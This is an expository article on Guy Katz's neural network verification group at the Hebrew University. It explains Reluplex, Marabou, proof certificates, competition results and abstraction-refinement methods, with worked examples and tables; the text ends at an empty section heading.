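# Guy Katz's neural network verification group at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem

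## From Reluplex at Stanford to a group in Jerusalem

Neural network verification means proving whether a trained network satisfies a stated property for every input in a given set. Testing can only sample such a set, which is usually infinite. Guy Katz, a computer scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, leads a group that builds tools for such proofs and applies them to networks that act as controllers. The work began with Reluplex, an algorithm that Katz and four Stanford colleagues published in 2017. His group now develops the successor program, Marabou, with Clark Barrett's group at Stanford.

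Katz completed his doctorate under David Harel at the Weizmann Institute in 2015, according to the Young Academy of Europe. He was a postdoctoral researcher with Barrett in 2016 and 2017 and joined the Hebrew University in 2018. His funders include the Israel Science Foundation and companies such as Airbus and Elbit. In 2023 the European Research Council awarded him a Starting Grant for "Verifiably Safe and Correct Deep Neural Networks". The Hebrew University (2023) reported that grants in that round ranged from 1.5 to 2.5 million euros each. In the project description on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, Katz writes that verification can so far handle only medium-sized networks, and he aims to verify networks orders of magnitude larger.

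### In what sense the group is a spin-off

Katz trained in Barrett's group, and his own group's first algorithm came from there, but there is no sign of a formal institutional spin-off. Barrett directs the Stanford Center for Automated Reasoning (Centaur). Centaur's *People* page does not name Katz, but it lists current members, and he was a postdoc who left years ago. Centaur's *Platinum Members* page gives 2022 as the first year of the centre's industrial affiliates programme, so the centre may not have existed under that name while Katz was at Stanford.

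Shared work connects Stanford and the Jerusalem group. Centaur's *Tools* page lists Marabou among the centre's own software, and Stanford University's *Clark Barrett* profile describes it as a Stanford project with Katz as collaborator. Seven of the seventeen authors on Wu, Isac and colleagues' (2024) paper describing Marabou 2.0 gave Stanford as an affiliation, and six gave the Hebrew University. The same year, the Computer-Aided Verification conference (CAV) gave its annual award to Reluplex's five authors, who were by then at Stanford, in Jerusalem and at the company Wing.

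### What a verifier decides

The networks in question consist of layers of nodes. Each node in a hidden layer takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result through an activation function. For a whole layer this reads

V_i = ReLU(W_i V_{i−1} + B_i),

where V_i is the list of values in layer i, W_i the table of weights and B_i the list of biases. ReLU is the function max(0, x). It passes a positive value unchanged, in which case the ReLU is active, and turns a negative value into zero, in which case it is inactive.

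A verification query consists of the network, a condition on its inputs and the negation of the desired output property, because the solver searches for a violation. Suppose a collision-avoidance network should advise no turn when the other aircraft is far away. The solver then searches for an input with a distant aircraft that makes the network advise a turn. SAT means such an input exists, and the solver returns it as a counterexample. UNSAT means none exists, so the property holds on the whole input set.

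A sound verifier gives no wrong answers. A complete verifier can in principle settle every query it accepts, but completeness sets no limit on how long that takes.

### Why the problem is hard

Without ReLUs, a query would be easy to solve because it would be a linear program, made up only of weighted sums and linear inequalities. Known algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A ReLU is not linear, because its graph has a kink at zero, but it is linear on either side of the kink. A solver can therefore make a case split, assuming in one copy of the query that the ReLU is active and in the other that it is inactive. Each further ReLU can double the number of copies, so a query with n ReLUs may require solving 2^n linear programs, or about 2 × 10^90 for n = 300.

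In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued that the problem itself is hard, not just this method of solving it, because it is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if one can check a proposed solution quickly. It is NP-complete if every other problem in NP also translates into it, so that a fast general method for it would solve them all.

Their proof translates 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a network. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of clauses, each joining three true-or-false variables (or their negations) with "or", and the question is whether some assignment makes all the clauses true. The network gets one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Negation becomes 1 − x. A clause with the three terms q1, q2 and q3 becomes

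y = 1 − max(0, 1 − q1 − q2 − q3),

which equals 1 as soon as one term is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The output node adds up the clauses, and the query asks whether the sum can reach the number of clauses.

The result stands, but *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) describes and repairs flaws in the 2017 proof. One flaw concerns inputs between 0 and 1. A network accepts any real number, so the translation has to force each input close to 0 or 1, but the extra nodes meant to do this fail to exclude values in between. For example, the clauses "a or a or a" and "not-a or not-a or not-a" contradict each other, so no assignment satisfies the formula. But if a is 0.5, the terms in each clause sum to 1.5, so both clauses come out as 1 and the query is SAT. An extended version of the Reluplex article corrects this flaw.

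The second flaw was in the argument that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues proposed guessing an input and running it through the network, but they did not show that whenever a suitable input exists, there is also one of polynomial length. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the state of each ReLU, which leaves a linear program with rational coefficients. If such a program has an optimal solution, it has one of polynomial length. Their proof also shows that the difficulty comes from the ReLUs and not from the infinite number of possible inputs, since the problem can be solved in polynomial time when the number of ReLUs is capped at a fixed value. Shrinking the network in other ways helps little, because the problem is NP-hard even with one hidden layer and a single output.

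### How Reluplex works

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and in practice SMT solvers often work well on NP-complete problems. These programs decide whether logical formulas over a theory such as real arithmetic have a solution. Reluplex is an SMT solver for real arithmetic with ReLUs added, and its central idea is to put off case splits for as long as possible.

Reluplex starts from the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear constraints. Simplex keeps a current value, a lower bound and an upper bound for every variable, along with a set of equations called the tableau. Each equation expresses one variable, called basic, in terms of the non-basic ones. Simplex can change a non-basic variable directly (an update) and then recalculate the basic variables from the equations. If a basic variable is out of bounds, simplex first swaps its role with that of a non-basic variable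 (a pivot), rewrites the equations to match, and then moves it back within bounds. The equations therefore always hold, but variables may temporarily be out of bounds. If a basic variable is out of bounds and no non-basic variable in its equation has room within its own bounds to move in the direction that would help, the constraints have no solution.

Reluplex allows ReLUs to fail for a time too. It represents each ReLU node by two variables, b for the weighted sum coming in and f for the value going out. The tableau connects b to the previous layer and f to the next one. The condition f = max(0, b) stands outside the tableau, and the current values may break it. In the 2017 experiments the search ran as follows:

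1. Bring every out-of-bounds variable back within its bounds by pivots and updates.
2. Look for a ReLU whose two variables disagree. If there is none, answer SAT.
3. Otherwise repair the pair, by setting f to max(0, b) or by setting b to the value of f, with a pivot first where necessary. The repair may push other variables out of bounds, in which case return to step 1.
4. Once the repairs to one ReLU reach a threshold, which was five in the experiments, split on it: require b ≥ 0 in one branch and b ≤ 0 in the other.

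The answer is UNSAT when every branch ends in a contradiction. The threshold guarantees that the search terminates, because the solver eventually splits on any ReLU whose constraint keeps being violated, and there are only finitely many ReLUs. A solver that split on every ReLU at once would have to check all 2^n cases.

Much of the saving comes from tighter bounds, which the solver often derives from the tableau as the search goes on. If the lower bound of a ReLU's input b rises above zero, that ReLU must be active and needs no split. Katz and his colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs removed the need to split on the rest. The solver also traces each contradiction to the split that caused it. If that was the fifth of eight nested splits, the solver can undo the eighth, seventh and sixth at once.

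They proved the algorithm sound and complete, but the proof assumes exact arithmetic, and the program used floating-point numbers for speed. Later work on Marabou addresses this gap.

### A worked example

The paper's example has one input x, two hidden ReLU nodes and one output y. The first node receives x, the second receives −x, and y is the sum of the two nodes' outputs. This makes y the absolute value of x, although Katz and colleagues describe it as always identical to x. The two are equal for the inputs they consider. The query is whether an input in [0, 1] can give an output in [0.5, 1]. The answer is plainly yes, so the example is useful for showing how the solver reaches it.

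The tableau begins with three auxiliary variables:

a1 = b1 − x, a2 = b2 + x, a3 = y − f1 − f2.

Each has a lower and upper bound of 0, which is how the solver enforces the network's equations. All the variables start at 0.

| Step | x | b1 | f1 | b2 | f2 | y | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Update y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a3 has become 0.5 |
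| Pivot a3 with f1, reset a3 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | f1 is 0.5 but max(0, b1) is 0 |
| Repair the first ReLU by raising b1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a1 has become 0.5 |
| Pivot a1 with x, reset a1 to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a2 has become 0.5 |
| Pivot a2 with b2, reset a2 to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

In effect, the solver started from the required output and carried the correction back through the network to the input. The second ReLU needed no repair, since max(0, −0.5) is 0. The solver returned SAT, with x = 0.5, after one ReLU repair and no case split. Splitting on both ReLUs at the start would have produced four linear programs.

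### The ACAS Xu study of 2017

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its inputs are the distance and direction of an intruding aircraft, the intruder's heading, both aircraft's speeds, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It returns one of five advisories: clear-of-conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its developers had used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, large enough to be a concern for certified avionics hardware, and were exploring neural networks that would need less than 3 megabytes. The prototype had 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time to lost separation. Each network took the other five values as inputs and had six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total. It gave each advisory a score and recommended the one with the lowest. Earlier dedicated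 verification tools had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden nodes.

Katz and colleagues first compared solvers on eight simple queries, which asked whether a given output could reach a given value, with a limit of four hours each. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three in about a second each and timed out on the others; judging by its logs, it failed whenever it had to split cases. The SMT solvers Yices and MathSat solved two each, and CVC4 and Z3 solved none. All eight queries had the answer SAT, so the comparison measured how fast the solvers find an example. It did not test how well they prove that no example exists, which is harder and more valuable.

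The second experiment, which used only Reluplex, did include such proofs. It covered ten properties, some on nearly all the networks and some on a single one.

| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the clear-of-conflict score stays below a threshold | 45 | held on 41, timed out on 4 |
| 2. Same situation: clear-of-conflict never has the worst score | 36 | held on 1, violated on 35 |
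| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: no clear-of-conflict | 42 | held on all |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: no clear-of-conflict | 42 | held on all |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | held |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: clear-of-conflict | 1 | held |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": clear-of-conflict or weak left | 1 | violated |
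| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": strong left | 1 | held |
| 10. Intruder far away, on another of the networks: clear-of-conflict | 1 | held |

That makes 171 pairs of a property and a network, with 130 proofs, 36 counterexamples and 5 timeouts. The 35 violations of property 2 came from the networks' strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far off. The team judged this behaviour acceptable, so the property was stricter than intended. The violation of property 8 was a real fault. Simulations had also shown this discrepancy with the lookup table, and the plan was to retrain the network.

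The Weizmann Institute of Science's *The Human Test for Computer-Written Code* (2017) quotes Katz as saying that every property held except one, which was later fixed. The results were less clear-cut, given the timeouts and the trouble with property 2. The article also says that the number of configurations fell from 2^300 to about a million. This fits property 1, which required the most computation, with roughly 1.5 million case splits and 110 hours of computing for the 41 networks on which it held.

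These proofs cover what one network advises for one set of sensor readings. They do not show that an aircraft following the advice from moment to moment will avoid a collision. Katz and colleagues left that to future work combining their method with others.

They also tested robustness by checking, for each of five input points, whether changing the input values by at most δ each could change the advisory. For one point, it could at δ = 0.05 but not at 0.025, so the safe margin lies between the two. Larger neighbourhoods took far longer to check. For another point, the proof took 6 seconds at δ = 0.01 and about four hours at δ = 0.1. Checking all inputs at once requires two copies of the network side by side, and therefore twice as many ReLUs, and Reluplex managed that only on small networks.

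## Marabou: solver comparisons and checkable proofs

Marabou began in 2019 as a from-scratch reimplementation of Reluplex. It had its own linear programming engine but, according to Wu and colleagues, only limited means of reasoning about a network's layers as a whole. The 2019 system description has thirteen authors, with Katz first and Barrett last. Haoze Wu, then at Stanford, is the first author of the paper on version 2.0, and Katz and Barrett are listed at the end.

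Judging by author lists, which are only a rough guide, Marabou's current default search procedure, DeepSoI, came mostly from Stanford, and the work on proof certificates came mainly from Jerusalem. Wu, Aleksandar Zeljić, Katz and Barrett published DeepSoI in 2022. Omri Isac is first author on most of the proof certificate work, though Barrett is often a co-author. Wu has since moved to Amherst College and still publishes with Katz.

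### One query, step by step

In Isac's (2026) tutorial, *Verification of DNNs with Marabou*, a query has the same form as in Reluplex, with equations for the weighted sums, bounds on the variables, and an input b and an output f for each ReLU.

Marabou first simplifies the query. For each ReLU with input b and output f, it adds an auxiliary variable a = f − b, which can never be negative. If the ReLU is active, a is 0, and if it is inactive, f is 0. A case split therefore only changes a bound on a or f, so the solver no longer has to add equations and rebuild the tableau. Wu and colleagues found that this more than halved the simplex engine's running time. Preprocessing also tightens bounds across all the constraints, removes ReLUs that can only be in one state, and merges variables that must be equal.

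Marabou next propagates the input bounds through the network layer by layer. Plain interval arithmetic loses information in this step. Suppose an input x between 0 and 1 feeds two ReLUs, each with weight 1, and the output is their difference. Each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic bounds the output between −1 and 1, although the true output is always 0. Marabou's default analysis, known as DeepPoly or CROWN, avoids this by expressing each node's bounds as linear functions of earlier nodes, so that x − x cancels. When a ReLU's input can have either sign, the analysis encloses the ReLU between straight lines. For example, if the input b lies between −1 and 1, the output f is at most (b + 1)/2. These bounds are safe but often loose, and Marabou recomputes them whenever the search reaches a new state.

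The solver then searches for an assignment. Reluplex repaired one violated ReLU at a time, and each repair could break others. DeepSoI instead tries to reduce the sum of all the ReLUs' violations to zero (SoI stands for "sum of infeasibilities"). The linear constraints already ensure that f ≥ 0 and f ≥ b, so a ReLU's violation can be measured as the smaller of f and f − b, which is 0 exactly when f = max(0, b). If b is 1 and f is 3, the violation is 2. The sum of these violations is not linear, but it becomes linear once the solver picks either f or f − b for each ReLU. DeepSoI minimises the resulting sum. If it reaches zero, the answer is SAT. Otherwise, DeepSoI changes some of its picks at random and tries again. Wu and colleagues state that the procedure provably converges to a solution if there is one, and that it consistently outperforms Reluplex's procedure in practice.

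If the search stalls, Marabou splits on the ReLU with the largest estimated effect on the total and restarts the search in both branches with tighter bounds. Like Reluplex, it returns UNSAT once every branch has failed. With several processors, Marabou can also divide the input region into pieces or run the same query with different random seeds.

This procedure is complete only for functions made of straight pieces, such as ReLU, maximum and absolute value. Marabou also accepts smooth functions such as the sigmoid, but has to approximate them.

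### Version 2.0 against an early version

Wu and colleagues compared Marabou 2.0 with an early version on 745 queries from four applications: loops in a robot's navigation, haze on images of traffic signs, activation patterns in the ACAS Xu networks, and explanations of a digit classifier's decisions. Each run was limited to one processor core, 8 GB of memory and one hour, and version 2.0 did not use external solvers. Version 2.0 was at least twice as fast on 428 queries, and at least ten times as fast on 263 of those. Median peak memory fell from 604 MB to 57 MB.

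The early version ran out of time on several of the robot queries, while version 2.0 proved them UNSAT in less than 14 minutes. Version 2.0 was not always faster, though. It took 71 seconds on one SAT query in the same set, compared with 17 for the early version. The two versions differ in many ways, so the test does not show how much of the gain came from DeepSoI. It also does not compare Marabou with other tools.

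### Results in the verification competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verification tools every year since 2020. The organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. In 2023 Marabou came second overall and first among tools that do not use a graphics processor (GPU). It solved 594 instances, while α,β-CROWN, whose team now works mainly at the University of Illinois, solved 721.

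Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) ranked Marabou third in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*. It was no longer the best tool running without a GPU, since PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, came second on the same type of machine. They list the same Marabou code version that Wu and colleagues give for 2023, so the entry may have been a year old. The ranking is also flawed because two other tools, NeuralSAT and CORA, lost points for correct answers in the wrong format. The organisers published rescored results in an appendix.

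Marabou does not appear in the next two rankings, in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The table gives the main ranking for each year.

| Year | Tools ranked | Highest possible score | First | Second | Marabou |
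|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8 | 1200 | α,β-CROWN, 1200.0 | PyRAT, 1000.8 | third, 751.0 |
| 2025 | 7 | 1600 | α,β-CROWN, 1566.9 | NeuralSAT, 1430.2 | not ranked |
| 2026 | 13 | 2400 | α,β-CROWN, 2344.0 | Vibecheck, 2278.6 | not ranked |

α,β-CROWN combines bound propagation on a GPU with case splits. Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, uses similar methods. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent.

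A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and a timeout scores nothing. The organisers then rescale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100. Speed matters only because there is a time limit, which for ACAS Xu is 116 seconds per query. Participants vote on which benchmarks go into the main ranking. A high score therefore shows that a tool handles many kinds of network and settles most queries within minutes on the given hardware. It is weaker evidence of how well the tool handles unusual properties. Marabou's Python interface lets users add their own constraints or link several copies of a network, for example to follow a robot over several steps, but until 2026 the competition's file format could not express properties that involve more than one network.

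Wu and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that Marabou trailed the GPU-based tools, especially on larger networks, and they were still planning to add GPU support. Marabou has not competed since then, so the rankings cannot show how large the gap is now.

### Wrong answers from verifiers

Anyone can check a SAT answer by running the counterexample through the network, but an UNSAT answer comes with no comparable evidence, so the user has to trust the solver. Solvers can be wrong because they are large programs with bugs, and most use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds results. Simplex reworks the same equations repeatedly, so rounding errors can build up, a weakness Marabou inherited from Reluplex.

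In 2024 the competing α,β-CROWN team found that the competition version of Marabou gave unsound results on vision transformers, a type of image-recognition network. Brix and colleagues explain in a footnote that Marabou passed the problem for these networks to the commercial optimiser Gurobi, which could report that no solution existed where counterexamples were expected.

Other tools have similar problems. Ladner and colleagues report that eight of the 13 tools in the main ranking for 2026 had at least one wrong answer or missing counterexample. Agate had 955, which its developer blames on a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94 and α,β-CROWN had one.

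Even these counts depend on how the organisers treat rounding. In 2025 they found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another, so they scored the results twice. They counted 62 errors across three tools when they required an exact violation. Allowing a tolerance of one millionth let them accept more counterexamples, which contradicted more of the other tools' UNSAT answers and raised the total to 495 errors across five tools. Most of the errors in both counts came from SobolBox, which relies on sampling and does not promise sound UNSAT answers. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample that needs the tolerance no longer counts against another tool's UNSAT answer.

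A false UNSAT answer is normally detected only if another tool finds a counterexample, so some errors probably go unnoticed. Two benchmarks help catch these errors. SoundnessBench, from the α,β-CROWN team, contains queries with deliberately hidden counterexamples. SAT ReLU turns 100 logical formulas with known answers into networks, using building blocks inspired by the Reluplex paper's NP-completeness proof. Both can expose a faulty solver, but neither can show that a particular UNSAT answer is correct.

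### Proof certificates

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, took a different approach: they made Marabou record why a query is UNSAT, in a form that a much simpler program can check. Their method rests on the Farkas lemma, a classical result about linear inequalities. Take these two:

x − 2y ≥ 3 and −2x + 4y ≥ −4.

Multiplying the first inequality by 2 and adding the second cancels the variables and leaves 0 ≥ 2, which is false. The multipliers 2 and 1 are therefore a complete proof that no x and y satisfy both inequalities. The lemma guarantees that whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some non-negative multipliers produce such a contradiction. Finding them may take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

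Marabou's constraints are equations plus bounds, so its certificates use a variant of the lemma. The multipliers combine the equations into one that no values within the bounds can satisfy. One list of multipliers is enough for a linear problem, but a network with ReLUs needs one for each branch. The full certificate is therefore a proof tree that mirrors the solver's case splits, with a contradiction at every leaf.

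Isac and his co-authors illustrate this with a network that has two inputs, x1 between 2 and 3 and x2 between −1 and 1, followed by two ReLUs in a row:

b1 = x1 − x2, b2 = −2·f1, y = f2.

The query asks whether y can lie between 0.25 and 0.5. The tree has three leaves:

- If the first ReLU is inactive, b1 is at most 0. But x1 − x2 is at least 2 − 1 = 1.
- If the first is active and the second inactive, f2 is 0. But y equals f2 and has to be at least 0.25.
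- If both are active, the equations combine into b2 = −2·x1 + 2·x2, which is at most −4 + 2 = −2. But an active ReLU needs b2 ≥ 0.

For the third leaf, the certificate stores the numbers −2, 1, 0, −2 and 0, one for each equation in that branch. The checker multiplies each equation by its number, adds the results and compares the sum with the bounds. It must also confirm that the two sides of each split cover all cases.

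Solvers also deduce bounds from the ReLUs. For instance, if b is at most 5, then f is at most 5. The certificate records this step as a lemma because it is not a combination of linear equations. The lemma contains multipliers that prove the bound on b and a rule that derives the bound on f from it.

Recording all this added an average of 5.7% to the running time in tests on ACAS Xu, and checking a certificate usually took much less time than solving the query. Marabou produced certificates for 113 of 180 benchmarks. The other 67 include queries with counterexamples, which cannot have a certificate of UNSAT. The certificates had more than 1.46 million leaves in total. Marabou's built-in checker confirmed over 99.99% of them, and a trusted SMT solver confirmed the rest.

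In 2024 the method did not cover every function that Marabou accepts, and according to Isac's 2026 tutorial, proofs are still unavailable when Marabou divides a query among several processors. A certificate also applies only to the network as a mathematical function computed with exact arithmetic. The deployed network rounds its results, so its behaviour very close to a property's boundary could differ.

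### Making the checker reliable and the proofs smaller

The built-in checker is part of Marabou, so it could also have bugs. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues began work on a replacement in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), and a full version followed in 2025. They wrote it in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover, so they could prove that the checker is correct. The new checker also uses exact arithmetic. It improves reliability rather than speed, because users no longer have to trust Marabou's search or its built-in checker, though they still depend on Imandra being sound.

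Certificates can be very large, which makes them slow to check. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2026), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, shrink them by tracing which lemmas each contradiction depends on and deleting the rest. They then look for other dependencies that the proof doesn't need. Across several benchmarks, their best algorithm made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but verification took 7% to 20% longer. Smaller proofs may matter more in future, because the organisers of VNN-COMP aim to require certificates for UNSAT answers in the long term.

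### Learning from contradictions

The same information can make the solver faster. Suppose a branch assumes that ReLU 1 is active, ReLU 2 inactive and ReLU 3 active, and the proof of its contradiction uses only the assumptions about ReLUs 1 and 3. Then ReLUs 1 and 3 can never both be active, so the solver can skip every other branch that assumes they are. This technique, called clause learning, is standard in solvers for logical formulas. In *PICID*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) apply it to neural network verification, using the proofs to guide what the solver learns.

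In March 2026, *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* extended the idea from one query to a series of them. Raya Elsaleh and Katz, at the Hebrew University, wrote it with Liam Davis and Haoze Wu, at Amherst. Users often ask many similar questions about one network, such as when they test one noise level after another to find how much noise a classifier tolerates. Marabou used to start each query from nothing, but it can now keep the combinations of ReLU states that it ruled out in earlier queries.

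Reusing results from an earlier query is sound only if the new query's input and output regions are contained in the earlier query's regions. A combination that is impossible with noise up to 0.1 is also impossible with noise up to 0.05, but the reverse need not hold. The program therefore reuses results only from queries with larger noise levels.

The authors tested this on three tasks:

| Task | Without reuse | With reuse |
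|---|---|---|
| Noise tolerance for 1,000 images of digits | 160 solved, 315.6 s on average | 185 solved, 233.5 s on average |
| 491 queries about a spacecraft docking controller | 489 solved, 84.1 s on average | 491 solved, 43.9 s on average |
| Smallest set of pixels that fixes a traffic-sign classification, 70 images | 848.5 pixels on average | 844.2 pixels on average |

The first two results are speed-ups of 1.35 and 1.92 times. The second speed-up applies only to hard queries, because the authors left out 189 others that Marabou had solved without dividing the input region. On the third task, the final explanations were barely smaller, though after the first 20 seconds or so the method tended to shrink them faster. The authors had started that task with 1,000 images, but Marabou recorded no reusable conflicts for 930 of them.

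## Abstraction-refinement: experiments with smaller networks

Marabou's search has become much faster, but the number of case splits can still grow exponentially with the size of the network. The Jerusalem group has therefore also tried to make the network smaller. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019), presented at CAV in 2020, describes how to replace a network with a simplified one whose output is never lower than the original's. The method is a form of abstraction-refinement, a standard technique in hardware and software verification that starts by verifying a simplified system and restores detail when the simplification causes a false alarm.

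The method works on networks with a single output y and on queries about whether y can exceed a number c. Adding a few neurons converts other properties to this form. For example, "y2 is greater than y1 or y3" becomes ReLU(y2 − y1) + ReLU(y2 − y3) > 0.

If the simplified network's output never exceeds c, the original's cannot either, so an UNSAT answer also holds for the original. But a SAT answer may come from a spurious counterexample, an input on which the simplified network's output exceeds c and the original's does not. Running the input through the original network shows whether it is spurious.

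### Four classes of neuron

Merging two arbitrary neurons could lower the output for some inputs, so the program first rewrites the network so that increasing a hidden neuron's value can only raise the output or only lower it, depending on the neuron.

The program first replaces every hidden neuron with two copies that have the same incoming weights. One copy keeps the positive outgoing weights (pos) and the other keeps the negative ones (neg). The program then works backwards from the output and splits each copy again, according to whether the neurons it feeds raise or lower the output. After that, increasing a given neuron's value can either only raise the output (inc) or only lower it (dec).

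Each neuron is now pos or neg, and also inc or dec, which makes four classes. The rewritten network computes the same function as the original but has up to four times as many hidden neurons. An ACAS Xu network grows from 300 to as many as 1,200.

### Why merging never lowers the output

Two neurons can merge if they are in the same layer and the same class. The merged neuron's outgoing weights are the sums of the two neurons' outgoing weights. Each incoming weight is the larger of the two neurons' corresponding weights if they are inc, and the smaller if they are dec.

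Take two neurons that are pos and inc, with values v1 and v2 and outgoing weights w1 and w2. The values they receive from the previous layer are ReLU outputs, so they are never negative, and larger incoming weights can only increase the result. The merged neuron's value v is therefore at least as large as both v1 and v2, and the next layer receives

(w1 + w2)·v ≥ w1·v1 + w2·v2.

Since both neurons are inc, this can only push the output up. This holds even when the outgoing weights are negative, because the neurons in the next layer that then receive less are ones whose decrease pushes the output up. For dec neurons, the smaller incoming weights lower the merged neuron's value, which again pushes the output up. For the first hidden layer, the argument also requires non-negative inputs, which shifting the input range can ensure.

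Merging as far as possible leaves at most four neurons in each hidden layer, or 24 in an ACAS Xu network.

### A worked example

Elboher and colleagues illustrate the method with three neurons of the same class (pos and inc), which receive two values, x1 and x2. The table shows what happens when x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.

| Neuron | Weight from x1 | Weight from x2 | Value | Refinement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
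| v1 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 9 |
| v2 | 4 | −1 | 4 | 0 |
| v3 | 2 | −3 | 2 | 4 |
| All three merged | 4 | −1 | 4 | |

The outgoing weights of v1 and v2 add up to 8, and v3's outgoing weight is 4. Merging v1 and v2 gives a neuron with the value 4, so the output is 8 × 4 + 4 × 2 = 40. The original network's output is lower because v1's outgoing weight is multiplied by 1 instead of 4. Merging v3 as well raises the output to 12 × 4 = 48. If the query is whether the output can exceed 45, the input (1, 0) is now a spurious counterexample.

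The program then chooses which neuron to split off. For each connection into an original neuron, it takes the change in weight caused by merging and multiplies it by the change in the neuron's value. The largest product is the neuron's score. For v1, the weight from x1 and the neuron's value both rose from 1 to 4, so the score is 3 × 3 = 9. The score for v3 is 2 × 2 = 4, and the score for v2 is 0 because its value did not change. The program therefore splits off v1 and leaves v2 and v3 merged, which lowers the output at (1, 0) by three times v1's outgoing weight. If that does not remove the counterexample, the program makes more splits.

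The process always ends if the solver finishes each query. All the merging happens before the first query, and every later step undoes part of it, so after finitely many steps no neurons remain merged and there are no more spurious counterexamples. This worst case takes a lot of computation, because the unmerged network can have four times as many hidden neurons as the original.

### The 2020 experiments

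The team used Marabou as the solver and compared their method with Marabou alone. In one experiment, they checked two properties on each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. In the other, they checked robustness around 20 input points per network, testing whether changing each input by at most 0.1 could make the second-best advisory overtake the best. Each query had a 20-hour limit.

| | 90 property queries | 900 robustness queries |
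|---|---|---|
| Solved with abstraction | 58 | 805 |
| Solved by Marabou alone | 35 | 893 |
| Median time with abstraction | 1,045 s | 0.026 s |
| Median time for Marabou alone | 63,671 s | 15.07 s |
| Average size of the final simplified network | 385 nodes | 104.4 nodes |

The medians cover only queries that both methods solved. In the property experiment, they leave out at least 23 queries that only the abstraction method solved, so they may understate its advantage. In the robustness experiment, they omit its main weakness, which is that it gave no answer within 20 hours on 88 queries that Marabou solved without abstraction. Marabou also solved all 805 queries that the abstraction method solved, so someone who needed an answer to every query would have done better without abstraction. The times also apparently exclude the construction of the simplified networks, which matters when the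 median is a fraction of a second.

The original networks have 310 nodes, including inputs and outputs, so the final networks in the property experiment were on average larger than the originals. They were still easier to verify, presumably because many of the original neurons remained merged.

Elboher and his co-authors found that merging as far as possible was almost always faster than stopping as soon as a sample input became a counterexample, though they had expected the more cautious approach to work best. Very coarse networks needed more rounds of refinement, but Marabou could solve each one quickly.

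### Reusing work after a refinement

In the 2020 method, Marabou restarts its search from scratch after each refinement. *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (Elboher, Cohen and Katz, 2022) lets it reuse some results from earlier searches. Suppose Marabou finds no violation in the part of the search where a merged inc neuron is active. If refinement splits that neuron into v1 and v2, Marabou can skip the corresponding part where both are active. In that part, the merged neuron would also be active and the coarser network's output would be at least as high, so a violation in the refined network would also have appeared in the coarser one. The shortcut is valid only where the two searches have made matching case splits and the neurons in later layers are in suitable states.

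On 1,080 ACAS Xu queries with a two-hour limit, the new version timed out on 102 and the 2020 method on 125. The bookkeeping took nearly 10% of the running time and requires changes inside the solver, whereas the 2020 method can use any sound and complete solver without modification.

### Convolutional networks

In a convolutional network, a common design for image recognition, a neuron in a convolutional layer receives values from only a small patch of the previous layer. In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz (2022) take advantage of this by cutting connections instead of merging neurons. Their program cuts all the incoming connections of selected neurons and treats those neurons as new inputs, which can take any value within precomputed bounds. It then deletes the earlier neurons that no longer affect the output.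 The simplified network can still produce every output that the original can, so a query that is UNSAT for the simplified network is also UNSAT for the original. Refinement restores the connections, starting with the neurons that seem most important to the query.

They tested this on three classifiers of handwritten digits, with 2,719, 4,564 and 4,636 neurons. With a one-hour limit, the method solved 13% more queries than Marabou alone, and on queries that both solved it took 15.7% less time on average. The benefit came from UNSAT queries, which often needed only a small network. For SAT queries, the program often had to restore the whole original network.

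### Raising the threshold

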